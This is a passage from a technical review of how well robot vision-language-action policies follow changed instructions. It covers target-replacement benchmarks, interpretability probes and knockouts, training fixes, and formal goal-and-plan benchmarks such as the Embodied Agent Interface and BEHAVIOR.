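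| Policy | Setting | Went for old object | Completed old task | Went for requested object | Completed requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 69.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 80.8% | 74.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 90.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 94.2% | 90.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 84.4% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
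| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, behave much like GR00T N1.7. Learning to predict video did not make these policies follow instructions, and neither did starting from a vision-language model.

Lack of skill explains little of this, because most trials, both in the simulator and on the real robot, went wrong before the hand touched anything. When π0.5 went for the requested object in the simulator, it completed the task in 88% of trials, compared with 80% for the old object. On the real robot the figures were 54% and 92%, so the less familiar objects may also have been harder for it to handle there.

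### Why the old task and the new one need separate scores

With its original instructions, π0.5 completed 98.2% of LIBERO-Object trials in the same study. After a target replacement, it completed the old task in 69.5% of trials and the new task in 11.5%. In about 19% it completed neither, so the new instruction often disrupted the old behaviour without producing the right one. An experimenter who recorded only the old task's completion rate could mistake all the other trials, almost a third of the total, for correct responses to the new instruction.

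Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, make this distinction explicit in their evaluation of BAS-VLA, a small network that corrects the output of an existing policy. Each test uses three instructions for one scene: the original, a paraphrase, and one that changes the task. The corrected action should stay the same for the first two and change for the third. To teach the network this, they use a penalty of the following form, where a(x) is the corrected action for instruction x, and c, u and b stand for the original, the paraphrase and the changed task:

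L = max(0, m − ‖a(b) − a(c)‖ + ‖a(u) − a(c)‖)

The double bars measure the distance between two actions. The penalty disappears once the changed task moves the action, in any direction, at least m farther from the original than the paraphrase does. The other two terms of the training objective keep the actions for the original and the paraphrase close to the demonstration and to each other. No term specifies what the new task requires, so a robot could satisfy the objective by swinging its arm into empty space whenever the task changed.

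The first set of results has the same gap. In a test that swaps milk for orange juice, the corrected version of π0.5 succeeded in 98.0% of trials with the original instruction and 97.5% with a paraphrase. Under the changed instruction, it scored 0.0%, the best possible result because this column records how often the robot completed the old task. The score shows that the robot stopped fetching the milk, but not whether it fetched the orange juice instead.

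Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how often the robot completed the new task. Across four target swaps, the correction raised this rate from 2.3% to 68.5%. This is a large improvement, but the user still didn't get the requested object in almost a third of trials, which can't be inferred from the 0.0%.

### Changing the destination

A new request can change the destination, spatial description or drawer action as well as the object. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, listed the feasible combinations of these four in LIBERO scenes and obtained 59 new tasks to add to the 40 original ones. They ran π0.5 on each task 20 times, and it succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

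| What changed | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | 13 | 0.0% |
| Description that picks out one of several identical objects | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

If a scene has k tasks and a policy always does the same one, its average success rate over them can't exceed 1/k. A policy that always did the old task would score zero on the new ones, so the instruction must have had some effect on π0.5. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 80% on tasks that changed the object. Hou and Zhao attribute the better results to new instructions that happened to resemble training instructions.

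The zero success rate for new destinations comes from 260 trials, which would put the true rate below about 1.4% if the trials were independent. But they consist of 13 instructions repeated 20 times each, so the evidence about destinations in general is weaker. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model "never redirects" to another location, but their score counts only completed tasks, so it can't show whether the arm carried the bowl to the old place or headed for the new one and failed there.

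### Random words, and why LIBERO-Goal is different

Jiang and colleagues also gave their four policies instructions that made no sense. In one condition, they replaced nouns in the instruction with random ones such as "volcano" or "umbrella". In the other, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one asking the robot to move a balloon towards a rusty clock. Each cell below gives the success rate on the old task with the original instruction, then with random nouns, then with a random sentence.

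| Tasks | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
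| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

A high third number in this table is a bad sign. FastWAM put the usual grocery in the basket in 87.0% of LIBERO-Object trials when given a sentence unrelated to groceries.

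On LIBERO-Goal, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced every policy's success rate to between 4.0% and 12.0%, about what choosing randomly among the suite's ten tasks would give. Those tasks share one scene, so the policies had to learn to use the words to tell them apart. The same network can therefore depend heavily on language in one scene and hardly at all in another.

The low scores on LIBERO-Goal don't show that the policies recognised a meaningless request. The table reports only completions of the old task, so a robot that did one of the other nine tasks scores zero, as does a robot that kept still. Random sentences may also disrupt the network, as an empty instruction can.

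Random nouns cause smaller drops partly because they leave much of the instruction intact. For LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues replaced only nouns from a list of 45, which includes "basket" and "bowl" but not "ketchup", "milk" or "stove". A request to put the ketchup in the basket could become one to put it in the volcano, which still names the right object. On LIBERO-Goal, "turn on the stove" would not change at all. The small drops in the middle column are therefore weak evidence that a policy ignores nouns. Target replacement provides much stronger evidence.

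### Whether the policies had a reason to listen

Each training scene in LIBERO had only one task, so the wording of the instruction made no difference in training. Failing a policy for ignoring it may therefore seem unfair. This lack of variety is common in other datasets too. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of VLA training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

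The objection is right about the cause, or a large part of it, so the results do not show that VLAs are incapable of following instructions. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the training does require language. Every scene in its simulated benchmark has at least two feasible targets, only one of which matches the instruction. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave each policy 100 demonstrations per task and scored "Reach", whether the hand came close to the requested object, separately from "Lift".

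With six objects of different categories on the table, π0.5 reached the right one in 82% of trials and lifted it in 57%. GR00T N1.7 reached it in 76% and lifted it in 17%, so most of its failures came after it reached the right object. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the target for π0.5 in 100 scenes containing unfamiliar objects. It reached the original target in 74% of trials and the replacement in 72%. π0.5 had gone for the old grocery in 86.5% of trials in Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO test, but after suitable training it could switch targets with almost no loss of accuracy.

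π0.5's understanding was still limited. In another task, two objects of the same kind stood on either side of a third, or at different distances from it, and the instruction identified one by its position. The four policies reached the correct object in 36% to 51% of trials, no better than choosing between the two at random. Although the instruction influenced which object π0.5 grasped, the policy almost always reached for something even when Zhao and colleagues named an object that wasn't in the scene. It did so in 99% of trials and lifted the wrong object in 66%.

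Training data is also not the whole explanation. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied twelve policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, where each block task used in their selection tests has one fixed goal. They restored the same starting state several times and asked for a different candidate object each time. The robot's choice is the first candidate it moves by at least 5 centimetres, and a state counts as a pass only if the robot chooses correctly for every request. A robot that always goes for the same object can never pass, but choosing at random sometimes works, for example a quarter of the time with two candidates.

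Ten of the policies together passed 3.9% of 1,000 states in this test, while random choice would pass 16%. (Li and colleagues left out the other two because one receives task names instead of instructions and one could barely do its training tasks.) Robots with fixed favourites would be expected to score below chance. The failure also appeared on unmodified training tasks, so the new scenes did not cause it, and Li and colleagues found that missing skills did not explain it either. Training on one-task scenes makes it possible for a policy to ignore language, but two policies trained on the same demonstrations did follow instructions about colour.

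In LIBERO-Goal, the policies needed the instruction to identify the task, and they used it. But π0.5 scored zero in LangGap on some new destinations in that same scene. A network can learn to tell ten sentences apart and use each as a label for one movement without learning what "on the stove" means in a new sentence. To check whether a policy understands instructions, a test needs requests that combine familiar words in new ways.

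Target replacement measures how a trained policy responds when people ask for different things in a familiar scene, as they do in a home or warehouse. For someone deciding whether to use a robot, it matters little that its training is to blame for a poor response. The test can't show why the policy responds as it does, which requires examining the network or changing its training.

### GPT-6 Astra on LIBERO-PRO

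General-purpose models do far better on these tests. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by a group calling itself the Joint Research Team, tested GPT-6 Astra on twelve benchmarks. The model scored nearly perfectly on the LIBERO family, which includes LIBERO-PRO. Within the normal step limits, it matched or beat the best published result on most of the twelve.

Before the test, the model studied the available training material and wrote a package of notes and reusable code, which the researchers froze and supplied in every trial. For LIBERO-PRO, the package consisted mainly of written strategies and advice on recovering from mistakes, which the model had gathered by exploring. The Joint Research Team acknowledges that such preparation helps most when the test tasks resemble the training tasks, as they do in the LIBERO family. Comparing these scores with those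 of trained policies therefore means comparing systems that prepared in very different ways.

A LIBERO-PRO score also combines changed requests with moved objects, new wording and new backgrounds. A robot with a near-perfect score can rarely have misread the goal in those tasks, but a low score could come from misunderstanding, poor execution or both. ManipScope offers a more direct comparison because it scores only the choice of object and tests different requests from the same starting state. An agent built on GPT-6 chose the correct object for every request in 88% of the states, compared with 3.9% for the trained policies.

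## Why a policy can register an instruction and still not follow it

A robot that delivers ketchup when asked for milk may have lost the word "milk" inside its network, or the word may have still been represented there but had too little influence on the arm. Both faults can produce the same behavior, so researchers record and alter the network's internal activity to tell them apart.

Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each as a long list of numbers, called its activations. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates these numbers with information from other tokens. π0.5 works in two stages. In the first, called "prefill", a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction together. In the second, a smaller network called the "action expert" starts from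 random numbers and refines them over ten rounds into a chunk of movements, using the results of prefill at every layer.

### Finding the target with a probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact, such as which object the user requested, from a network's activations. Jiang and colleagues fitted probes to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 60 combinations of scene and requested object from LIBERO-Object and 36 from a real robot. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the instruction's tokens into one vector h, calculated a score for every candidate object as Wh + b, and predicted the object with the highest score. On held-out examples, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular robot tasks. Yet the fine-tuned policies mostly went for the old object.

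Fine-tuning therefore did not erase the target's identity. But the probe's test is easy to pass, because its input tokens include the object's own name. The probe could fail only if the network had destroyed the difference between "milk" and "ketchup", so its success doesn't show that the network had connected the word "milk" to the carton on the table.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a similar mismatch. In each of five VLAs, a probe could classify prompts by type with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the experimenters told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

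A small invented example shows why a network need not use what a probe can find. Suppose the ketchup is on the left, the milk is on the right, and one number decides which way the robot goes:

x = 0.6s + 0.4t

The robot goes left if x = 0.6s + 0.4t is positive and right if it is negative. The scene signal s is +1 because this table has always appeared with ketchup requests. The target signal t is +1 for a ketchup request and −1 for a milk request. A request for milk gives x = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the robot still goes left. A probe could read t perfectly even if t's weight were zero, since fitting the probe doesn't involve the weights that later layers apply. To find t's weight, a researcher has to change t and measure how x changes.

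### Whether the words reach the movement

The action lens of Jiang and colleagues measures how far a new instruction changes the action that a policy is preparing. A policy normally converts activations into a movement only after the final layer. The lens applies the same conversion after every layer, which gives a rough prediction of the action at that point. It then compares the prediction under a changed instruction q with the prediction under the original:

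D_q(s, l) = (1/d) ‖â_q(s, l) − â_orig(s, l)‖²

Here â is the predicted action, l is the layer, s is the round of refinement, and d is the number of values in the action. D is therefore the average squared difference per value.

Jiang and colleagues recorded one successful LIBERO-Object trial for each of their four policies. At every point where the policy had planned new movements, they recalculated the plan with other instructions, without carrying it out, and kept the images, the arm's position and the random starting numbers the same. Random sentences generally changed the predicted action most, followed by requests for another visible object, then nouns for things that were not in the scene.

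So the words affect the computation that produces the movement. But D measures only the size of the change, not its direction. In the invented example, the new request moves x from 1.0 to 0.2, a large change, and the robot still fetches the ketchup. A large D is not a sign of understanding, since the largest values came from sentences unrelated to the task. The ranking is also tentative because each policy had only one trial.

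### Attention and the pull of the scene

Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action. For each input token, they added up the vectors that attention passes from it to the action tokens, over all layers, and measured the length of the sum. A token's share is that length divided by the total for all input tokens. In π0.5, instruction tokens had a share of 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 9.7% on the real robot. The corresponding figures for GR00T N1.7 were 18.5% to 23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%. Images or the robot's state contributed more.

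These shares are a poor guide to how much the words matter. π0.5's share barely varies within LIBERO, but with random sentences its success collapsed on LIBERO-Goal and fell far less on LIBERO-Long. On the standard RoboTwin scenes, the share is tiny, yet random sentences reduced its successes by about a third.

Attention can also show which part of the image the policy links to a word. In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed π0.5's target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. Attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked it up. This suggests that the policy failed to link the new name to the right bottle, but it is only a single case.

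The team also compared π0.5's activations before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, requests for the same object produced similar activations in different scenes. Afterwards, the middle layers grouped the requests mainly by scene, whatever object they named. To quantify the shift, Jiang and colleagues broke the activations down into 12 recurring patterns and calculated how much of the variation in each pattern only the target could explain:

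U_target = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene alone)

R² is the proportion of the variation that a statistical model explains. U_scene is the same calculation with the roles reversed. From the second layer onwards, fine-tuning lowered U_target and raised U_scene for all 12 patterns.

This fits the behaviour well, since a network that learns from one task per scene could be expected to become organised around scenes. But Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the reorganisation causes the failure to follow instructions. They had no policy that followed instructions for comparison, and such a policy might show the same shift.

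### Blocking the routes from words to actions

An attention knockout blocks some tokens from drawing on others to test whether a policy relies on that route. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) used knockouts in *VLA-Trace* and measured how often the robot still completed its task. The table gives π0.5's success rates over 200 trials per suite.

| Blocked route | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long |
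|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| From text to actions | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| From images to actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Between text and images during prefill | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Between text and images, and from text to actions | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |

The LIBERO-Goal results are the most informative because π0.5 needs the instruction to tell those ten tasks apart. Blocking the direct route from text to actions did not reduce success there, but blocking the exchange between text and images reduced it to about the rate expected from choosing a task at random. The instruction must therefore reach the arm mostly through the image tokens, which take in information from the text during prefill. In an attention share, this indirect influence is counted as coming from the images, so the role of language is underestimated.

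When Shi and colleagues blocked both routes, no words could reach the action expert. The success rates in the last row resemble those that *When Vision Overrides Language* measured for π0.5 with a blank instruction (68.2%, 56.6%, 10.2% and 71.6%). This similarity suggests that the knockout removed the instruction and left the policy to act on the scene.

A knockout can also damage a network in ways unrelated to missing information. On LIBERO-Long, blocking the exchange between text and images reduced success to zero, but blocking the text as well brought it back to 71.5%, so the exchange can't have been essential. Text that had never mixed with the images probably confused the action expert, which had not encountered such activations in training. Similar damage may have contributed to the drop to 39.0%, because the blocked text includes a start marker and a line break. When Shi and colleagues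 blocked only the words of the instruction, success fell by 1.3 points on average.

OpenVLA, an older policy, responds differently. Blocking the route from text to actions reduced its success rate from between 58.0% and 75.5% to zero on every suite. OpenVLA processes the image before the text, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the image tokens can't contain information from the instruction. The blocked text also includes a fixed question that surrounds every instruction, and losing that question may account for part of the drop. Even so, the instruction may reach the actions by different routes in different VLAs.

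### Replacing the activations

Activation injection can test whether activations control a robot's behaviour, which a probe can't show. The experimenter records activations while a policy does task A, then writes them over the corresponding activations while the policy faces task B. If the robot's behaviour changes towards task A, the injected activations can control it.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* injected activations from one task into layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert at every step of another task. Across 1,968 pairings, the resulting actions resembled the injected task's more than the requested task's 99.6% of the time. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. A real arm carried out the injected task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without injection. When the experimenters moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres,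 the hand still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

The paper concludes that VLAs run "motor programs" tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The injection experiment is weak evidence for this because the experimenters overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Almost nothing after that point could respond to the new scene, so even a policy that tracks objects perfectly would have repeated the recorded movement. On the real arm, the policy went to the object's new position when the experimenters didn't overwrite its activations.

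Injecting activations into the vision-language part gives more evidence about how policies follow instructions. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of LIBERO-Goal trials. Restoring the vision-language activations from a run with the correct instruction raised this to 80%, compared with 90% in normal runs. Those activations also contained the recorded images, so some of the recovery could come from replaying what the policy had seen. A narrower edit avoids most of this problem because it changes only the positions that normally hold the instruction. Without any instruction, this edit restored the choice of goal in four of five VLAs, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. These policies can therefore act on goal information in their vision-language part when it is strong enough.

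### Lifting a heavy object like a light one

A policy can also fail to use information about how to handle an object. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, first used probes on seven VLAs to predict which of two objects was heavier. Probes that used the activations for the objects' names were right about 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

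Xu then made containers heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks and signalled the change to six policies. For sealed containers, the instruction mentioned a "full carton of milk", for example, and the carton's mass rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. For open containers, the camera images showed coffee or soup inside. People lift heavier objects later and more slowly, so Xu compared the first ten commands after each grasp:

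R = (average difference between setups) / (average difference between repeated trials of the same setup)

Most R values were close to 1, which means that the cue changed the lift no more than chance variation would. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction called the container "full", but it did the same when the instruction said "empty". Two other policies, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA, lifted visibly full containers faster.

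Success rates fell for every policy, but the added weight was not always the cause. SmolVLA's rate dropped from 71% to 12% with "full" containers, but rewording the object's name at the original weight lowered it nearly as much. The effect of weight is clearer for open containers, where the instruction stayed the same. There, π0.5 fell from 90% to 77% and π0-FAST from 93% to 74%.

These policies largely repeated a learned lift, but their training did little to encourage anything else. Every object in LIBERO has the same density, and the containers weigh between 5 and 68 grams. The probing results also come from the policies before their LIBERO training, so they don't show how much information about mass remained in the versions that did the lifting.

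### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

If an instruction pushes the action in the right direction but too weakly, amplifying the push should make the robot more obedient. *When Vision Overrides Language* does this with counterfactual action guidance, which calculates one action with the instruction and one from the images alone:

a_CAG = a_vision + ω(a_instruction − a_vision)

With ω = 1, the policy behaves as usual, and a higher ω amplifies any difference the instruction makes. In the invented example, the vision-only value of x is 0.6 and a request for milk lowers it to 0.2. With ω = 2, the result is 0.6 + 2(0.2 − 0.6) = −0.2, and the robot turns towards the milk. If the instruction did not change x, raising ω would have no effect.

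The simpler version of the method gets the vision-only action by giving the same policy a blank instruction. The other trains a separate network that never receives language. The results below are for π0.5 with ω = 1.5, averaged over the four LIBERO-CF suites.

| Version | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
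| Guidance with a blank instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance with a separate vision-only network | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Results from the CF-Object suite suggest that, under guidance, the instruction pushes the hand towards the right target, not just away from the old object. The action lens could not establish this. With the separate network, π0.5 touched the old object less often, down from 68.8% to 49.8%, and the requested object more often, up from 11.4% to 34.0%. If the hand had merely been avoiding the old object, its new touches would probably have been spread over the other groceries.

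Too much guidance makes the movements less accurate, and guidance can't give a policy a skill it lacks. Guidance also helps much less when language has little effect on the policy to begin with. For example, OpenVLA-OFT with ω = 3 improved only from 0.4% to 2.1% on the requested tasks.

The training data also affects whether a policy follows an instruction. In tests on a real robot, the same researchers trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two of each alternative. On four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials without guidance, and in 8, 20 and 30 with it. Some of the gain from extra demonstrations may come from learning the movement rather than from better use of language. But guidance helped at every level of data, which suggests that the instruction had too little influence on the policy even after training on the alternatives.

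### Learning from mismatched instructions

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) changes the training method without collecting more demonstrations. Ordinary imitation trains a policy only on correct pairs of instructions and movements. *CounterAlign* also creates wrong pairs, for example by attaching a request for one task to a movement from another. It avoids using an instruction too similar to the original, since the same movement might be right for both.

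One network learns to tell the correct pairs from the wrong ones, and a second learns to tell the demonstrator's movements from the policy's own. Their outputs, D_rel and D_adv, form a reward:

r = (1 − w) log D_adv + w log D_rel

The weight w sets how much the match with the instruction counts toward the reward. The policy then learns from this reward by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only the recorded demonstrations.

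Kondoh and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, including its changed tasks. They also tested a version trained with reinforcement learning but without mismatched pairs.

| Changed tasks in | Original π0.5 | Reinforcement learning only | With mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 55% | 60% | 63% |
| LIBERO-Object | 10% | 22% | 26% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 17% | 29% | 46% |
| LIBERO-Long | 17% | 14% | 29% |

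The average rises from about 25% to 31% with reinforcement learning alone and to 41% when the mismatched pairs are added. The pairs add 10 points here, where the instruction changes, but only about 3 on tests that move the objects and keep the task. This difference is what one would expect if ordinary imitation had taught the policy to neglect the instruction. All three versions learned from the same demonstrations, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

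Neither repair makes π0.5 follow instructions reliably. Even with the mismatched pairs, it failed 74% of the changed tasks in LIBERO-Object, though the success rate doesn't show how often it chose the wrong object. With the stronger form of guidance, it still completed the old task more often than the one in the instruction.

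## Testing knowledge of goals, steps and their order

Target replacement tests one part of a task, usually which object the robot should move. But a robot asked to put the milk in the fridge and close the door can choose the right carton and still fail because it never opened the fridge. To test knowledge of the whole task, researchers often leave out the robot arm and have a language model write the goal or plan in a formal notation that a program can check.

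### The Embodied Agent Interface

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides this knowledge into four separate tests, because a final success rate doesn't show which ability a model lacks. The models receive a text description of the scene that lists objects, their states and their relations, so errors in visual perception can't cause a failure. In each test, existing data or standard software handles the other parts of the task, so a model that misinterprets goals can still do well on planning.

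| Test | What the model receives | What it writes | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Starting state and an instruction in English | A formal goal | Overlap with the correct goal |
| Subgoal decomposition | Starting state and the formal goal | A series of intermediate states | A search program fills in the actions, and a simulator checks whether they run and reach the goal |
| Action sequencing | Starting state, the formal goal and the rules for each action | A series of actions | The simulator runs them and makes the same two checks |
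| Transition modelling | Starting state, the goal and the names of the actions | Each action's preconditions and effects | Overlap with an expert's version, and whether a planning program can find a plan with them |

The goals and subgoals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at different times. Li and colleagues use only "and", "or", "not", quantifiers such as "all", and one temporal connective, "then". A condition without "then" is satisfied if it is true at some moment in the trial. The formula "φ₁ then φ₂" is satisfied if the trial can be cut in two so that the first part satisfies φ₁ and the second satisfies φ₂. The researchers did not implement the operators for "always" and "until", so their version can't express a constraint such as keeping the carton upright throughout.

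### The milk and the fridge in four tests

Suppose the milk is on the counter, the fridge is closed and the robot has one arm. In a simplified version of the notation, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", the correct goal is:

inside(milk, fridge) ∧ ¬open(fridge)

A good series of subgoals is:

open(fridge) **then** holding(milk) **then** inside(milk, fridge) **then** ¬open(fridge)

The actions are to walk to the fridge, open it, walk to the counter, grasp the milk, walk back, put the milk inside and close the door. For the action put_inside(milk, fridge), the transition model is:

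Preconditions: holding(milk) ∧ open(fridge) ∧ next_to(robot, fridge)

Effects: inside(milk, fridge) ∧ ¬holding(milk)

The closed door can cause a different error in each test. In goal interpretation, a model may list open(fridge) as part of the final goal, because the door has to be open at some point. GPT-4o made this mistake in a task about getting a drink, when it included an open freezer in the goal. A robot with that goal could carry out every step perfectly and leave the door open. In subgoal decomposition, a model may leave out the open door, and the search program may then find no short series of actions that gets the milk from the robot's hand into the fridge. In action sequencing, if the model leaves out opening the door, the simulator stops at the attempt to put the milk into the closed fridge and records a missing step.

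An error in transition modelling is harder to notice. If the model leaves open(fridge) out of the preconditions, the planning program will produce a plan that never opens the door. The planning score counts this as a success because it requires only that the program find a plan. Li and colleagues report that models tend to leave object states out of preconditions, and warn that the resulting plans may not work in the actual environment.

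The overlap score has a weakness too. Precision is the share of the model's conditions that are correct, recall is the share of the correct conditions that the model listed, and the F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that lists only inside(milk, fridge) has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that lists both correct conditions and adds holding(milk) has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. A robot that meets the first goal puts the milk away but may leave the fridge door open. The second goal scores higher even though it is impossible to meet, since the robot can't be holding the milk once it has put it down in the fridge.

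### Results from 2024 to 2026

Li and colleagues tested 18 language models on two household simulators. They used 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, which averaged 14.6 steps, and 338 instructions from VirtualHome, which averaged 8.8 steps. These are the results of two of the strongest models, in per cent.

| Test | o1-preview, BEHAVIOR | o1-preview, VirtualHome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BEHAVIOR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, VirtualHome |
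|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation (F1) | 81.6 | 42.7 | 82.7 | 33.0 |
| Subgoal decomposition (success) | 60.0 | 89.4 | 39.0 | 89.1 |
| Action sequencing (success) | 81.0 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| Transition modelling (F1) | 69.5 | 48.0 | 67.9 | 48.9 |
| Transition modelling (plan found) | 89.0 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 80.5 |

On BEHAVIOR, the two models were about equally good at stating the goal, but o1-preview was far better at working out the steps. The results depend heavily on the simulator, so they don't measure a fixed ability of each model. On VirtualHome, goal scores were low mostly because the models listed too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 98.8% of the actions that the goals required, but only 14.0% of the actions it named were correct.

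These models are now old, and newer results on the same tests are patchy. *ReCAPA* (2026), a method for correcting a plan before its errors spread, reports a goal score of 84.8% on BEHAVIOR, 77.0% success in action sequencing and 53.0% in subgoal decomposition. Its goal score is higher than o1-preview's 2024 figure, but it trails by 4 points on sequencing and 7 on subgoals, although the paper claims to surpass o1-preview.

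A newer system may also skip one of the four abilities. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that explore a scene and then plan under formal rules, but a simple program extracts their goal from the benchmark's annotation. Their success rate therefore reflects how well they explore and plan, but not how well they understand a request.

### How much of a low score is due to format

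A model can plan correctly and still fail because it writes "refrigerator" where the simulator expects "fridge", or misplaces a bracket. Li and colleagues counted such errors separately in action sequencing. They were rare on BEHAVIOR. GPT-4o used a name the simulator didn't recognise in 1% of tasks, but it left out a necessary step in 36% and put steps in the wrong order in 9%. Its low score there came almost entirely from bad planning.

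On VirtualHome, o1-preview produced unreadable output in 6.6% of tasks, used unrecognised names in 11.5% and left out steps in 12.1%. More than half of its recorded errors were therefore in the grammar or vocabulary of its answers. Not all of these were harmless, because an unrecognised name can also refer to an object the model made up.

Format errors can lower smaller models' scores much more. In *Structured Self-Consistency*, Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested two seven-billion-parameter models on VirtualHome. They sampled five answers to each question, discarded any that broke the format or used unknown actions, and took the most common of the rest. For OpenPangu-7B, this raised the F1 score in transition modelling from 6.2% to 42.1% and success in action sequencing from 14.4% to 32.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, transition modelling improved from 16.2% to 44.3%, but action sequencing rose only from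 32.5% to 35.7%.

The model's weights didn't change, so much of the original deficit can't have been a lack of knowledge. But voting also removes mistakes in content, and Xu and colleagues did not test the format check alone. Their figures need some caution too, because they report an overall precision of 53.9% for OpenPangu-7B in goal interpretation with the new method, but below 30% in each of the three categories that make up the total.

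*Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) trains a model in two separate stages. The model first learns the output convention of the Embodied Agent Interface, then learns to choose among complete goals that it has generated itself. Comparing this model with one that lacks this training partly measures familiarity with the notation.

Even a perfectly formatted answer can lose marks for reasons other than misunderstanding. For the task "cleaning sneakers", the official goal includes having the shoes on the floor, which every model left out. Li and colleagues attribute this to people leaving such details unsaid in everyday language. That is plausible, but it means the models lost marks for failing to guess what the annotator had in mind. Their other example is more convincing. When asked to serve a meal, every model put the chicken directly on the table instead of on a plate.

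### Goals and partial credit in BEHAVIOR

BEHAVIOR and its larger successor BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 everyday activities, state goals as logical conditions in a language called BDDL. The conditions can apply to whole groups of objects. For example, a request to put one apple in each jar becomes:

(forpairs (?jar ?apple) (inside ?apple ?jar))

With two apples and two jars, either apple can go in either jar, so there are two acceptable results. Li and colleagues expanded each of their 100 BEHAVIOR goals this way and found an average of more than 4,000 acceptable combinations per task. A robot can therefore choose its own arrangement without losing marks.

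They also defined a partial score for goals of this kind. For each acceptable combination, it takes the share of conditions that are true at the end, and the robot gets the highest of these shares:

partial score = max over combinations (conditions true at the end / conditions in the combination)

This ignores how the robot got there and what it would have to do next. In the milk task, a robot that stands still for the whole trial scores 50%, because the fridge starts out closed. A robot that has opened the fridge and is carrying the milk towards it when time runs out scores zero.

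Partial credit can also reward the wrong plan. In a classic planning problem known as the Sussman anomaly, a blue block sits on a red one, and a green block stands beside them. The goal is a tower with red on green and green on blue. A robot that puts green on blue and stops there scores 50% because it has met one of the two conditions, but it would have to undo that move to finish the tower because the red block is now at the bottom of the pile. A robot that makes the correct first move, taking the blue block off the red one, and then stops scores 0%.

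To avoid this, a benchmark can give credit for reaching particular steps in a valid plan, but then it has to recognise every valid plan, which is hard when a task has thousands of acceptable results.

### Coarse and detailed instructions

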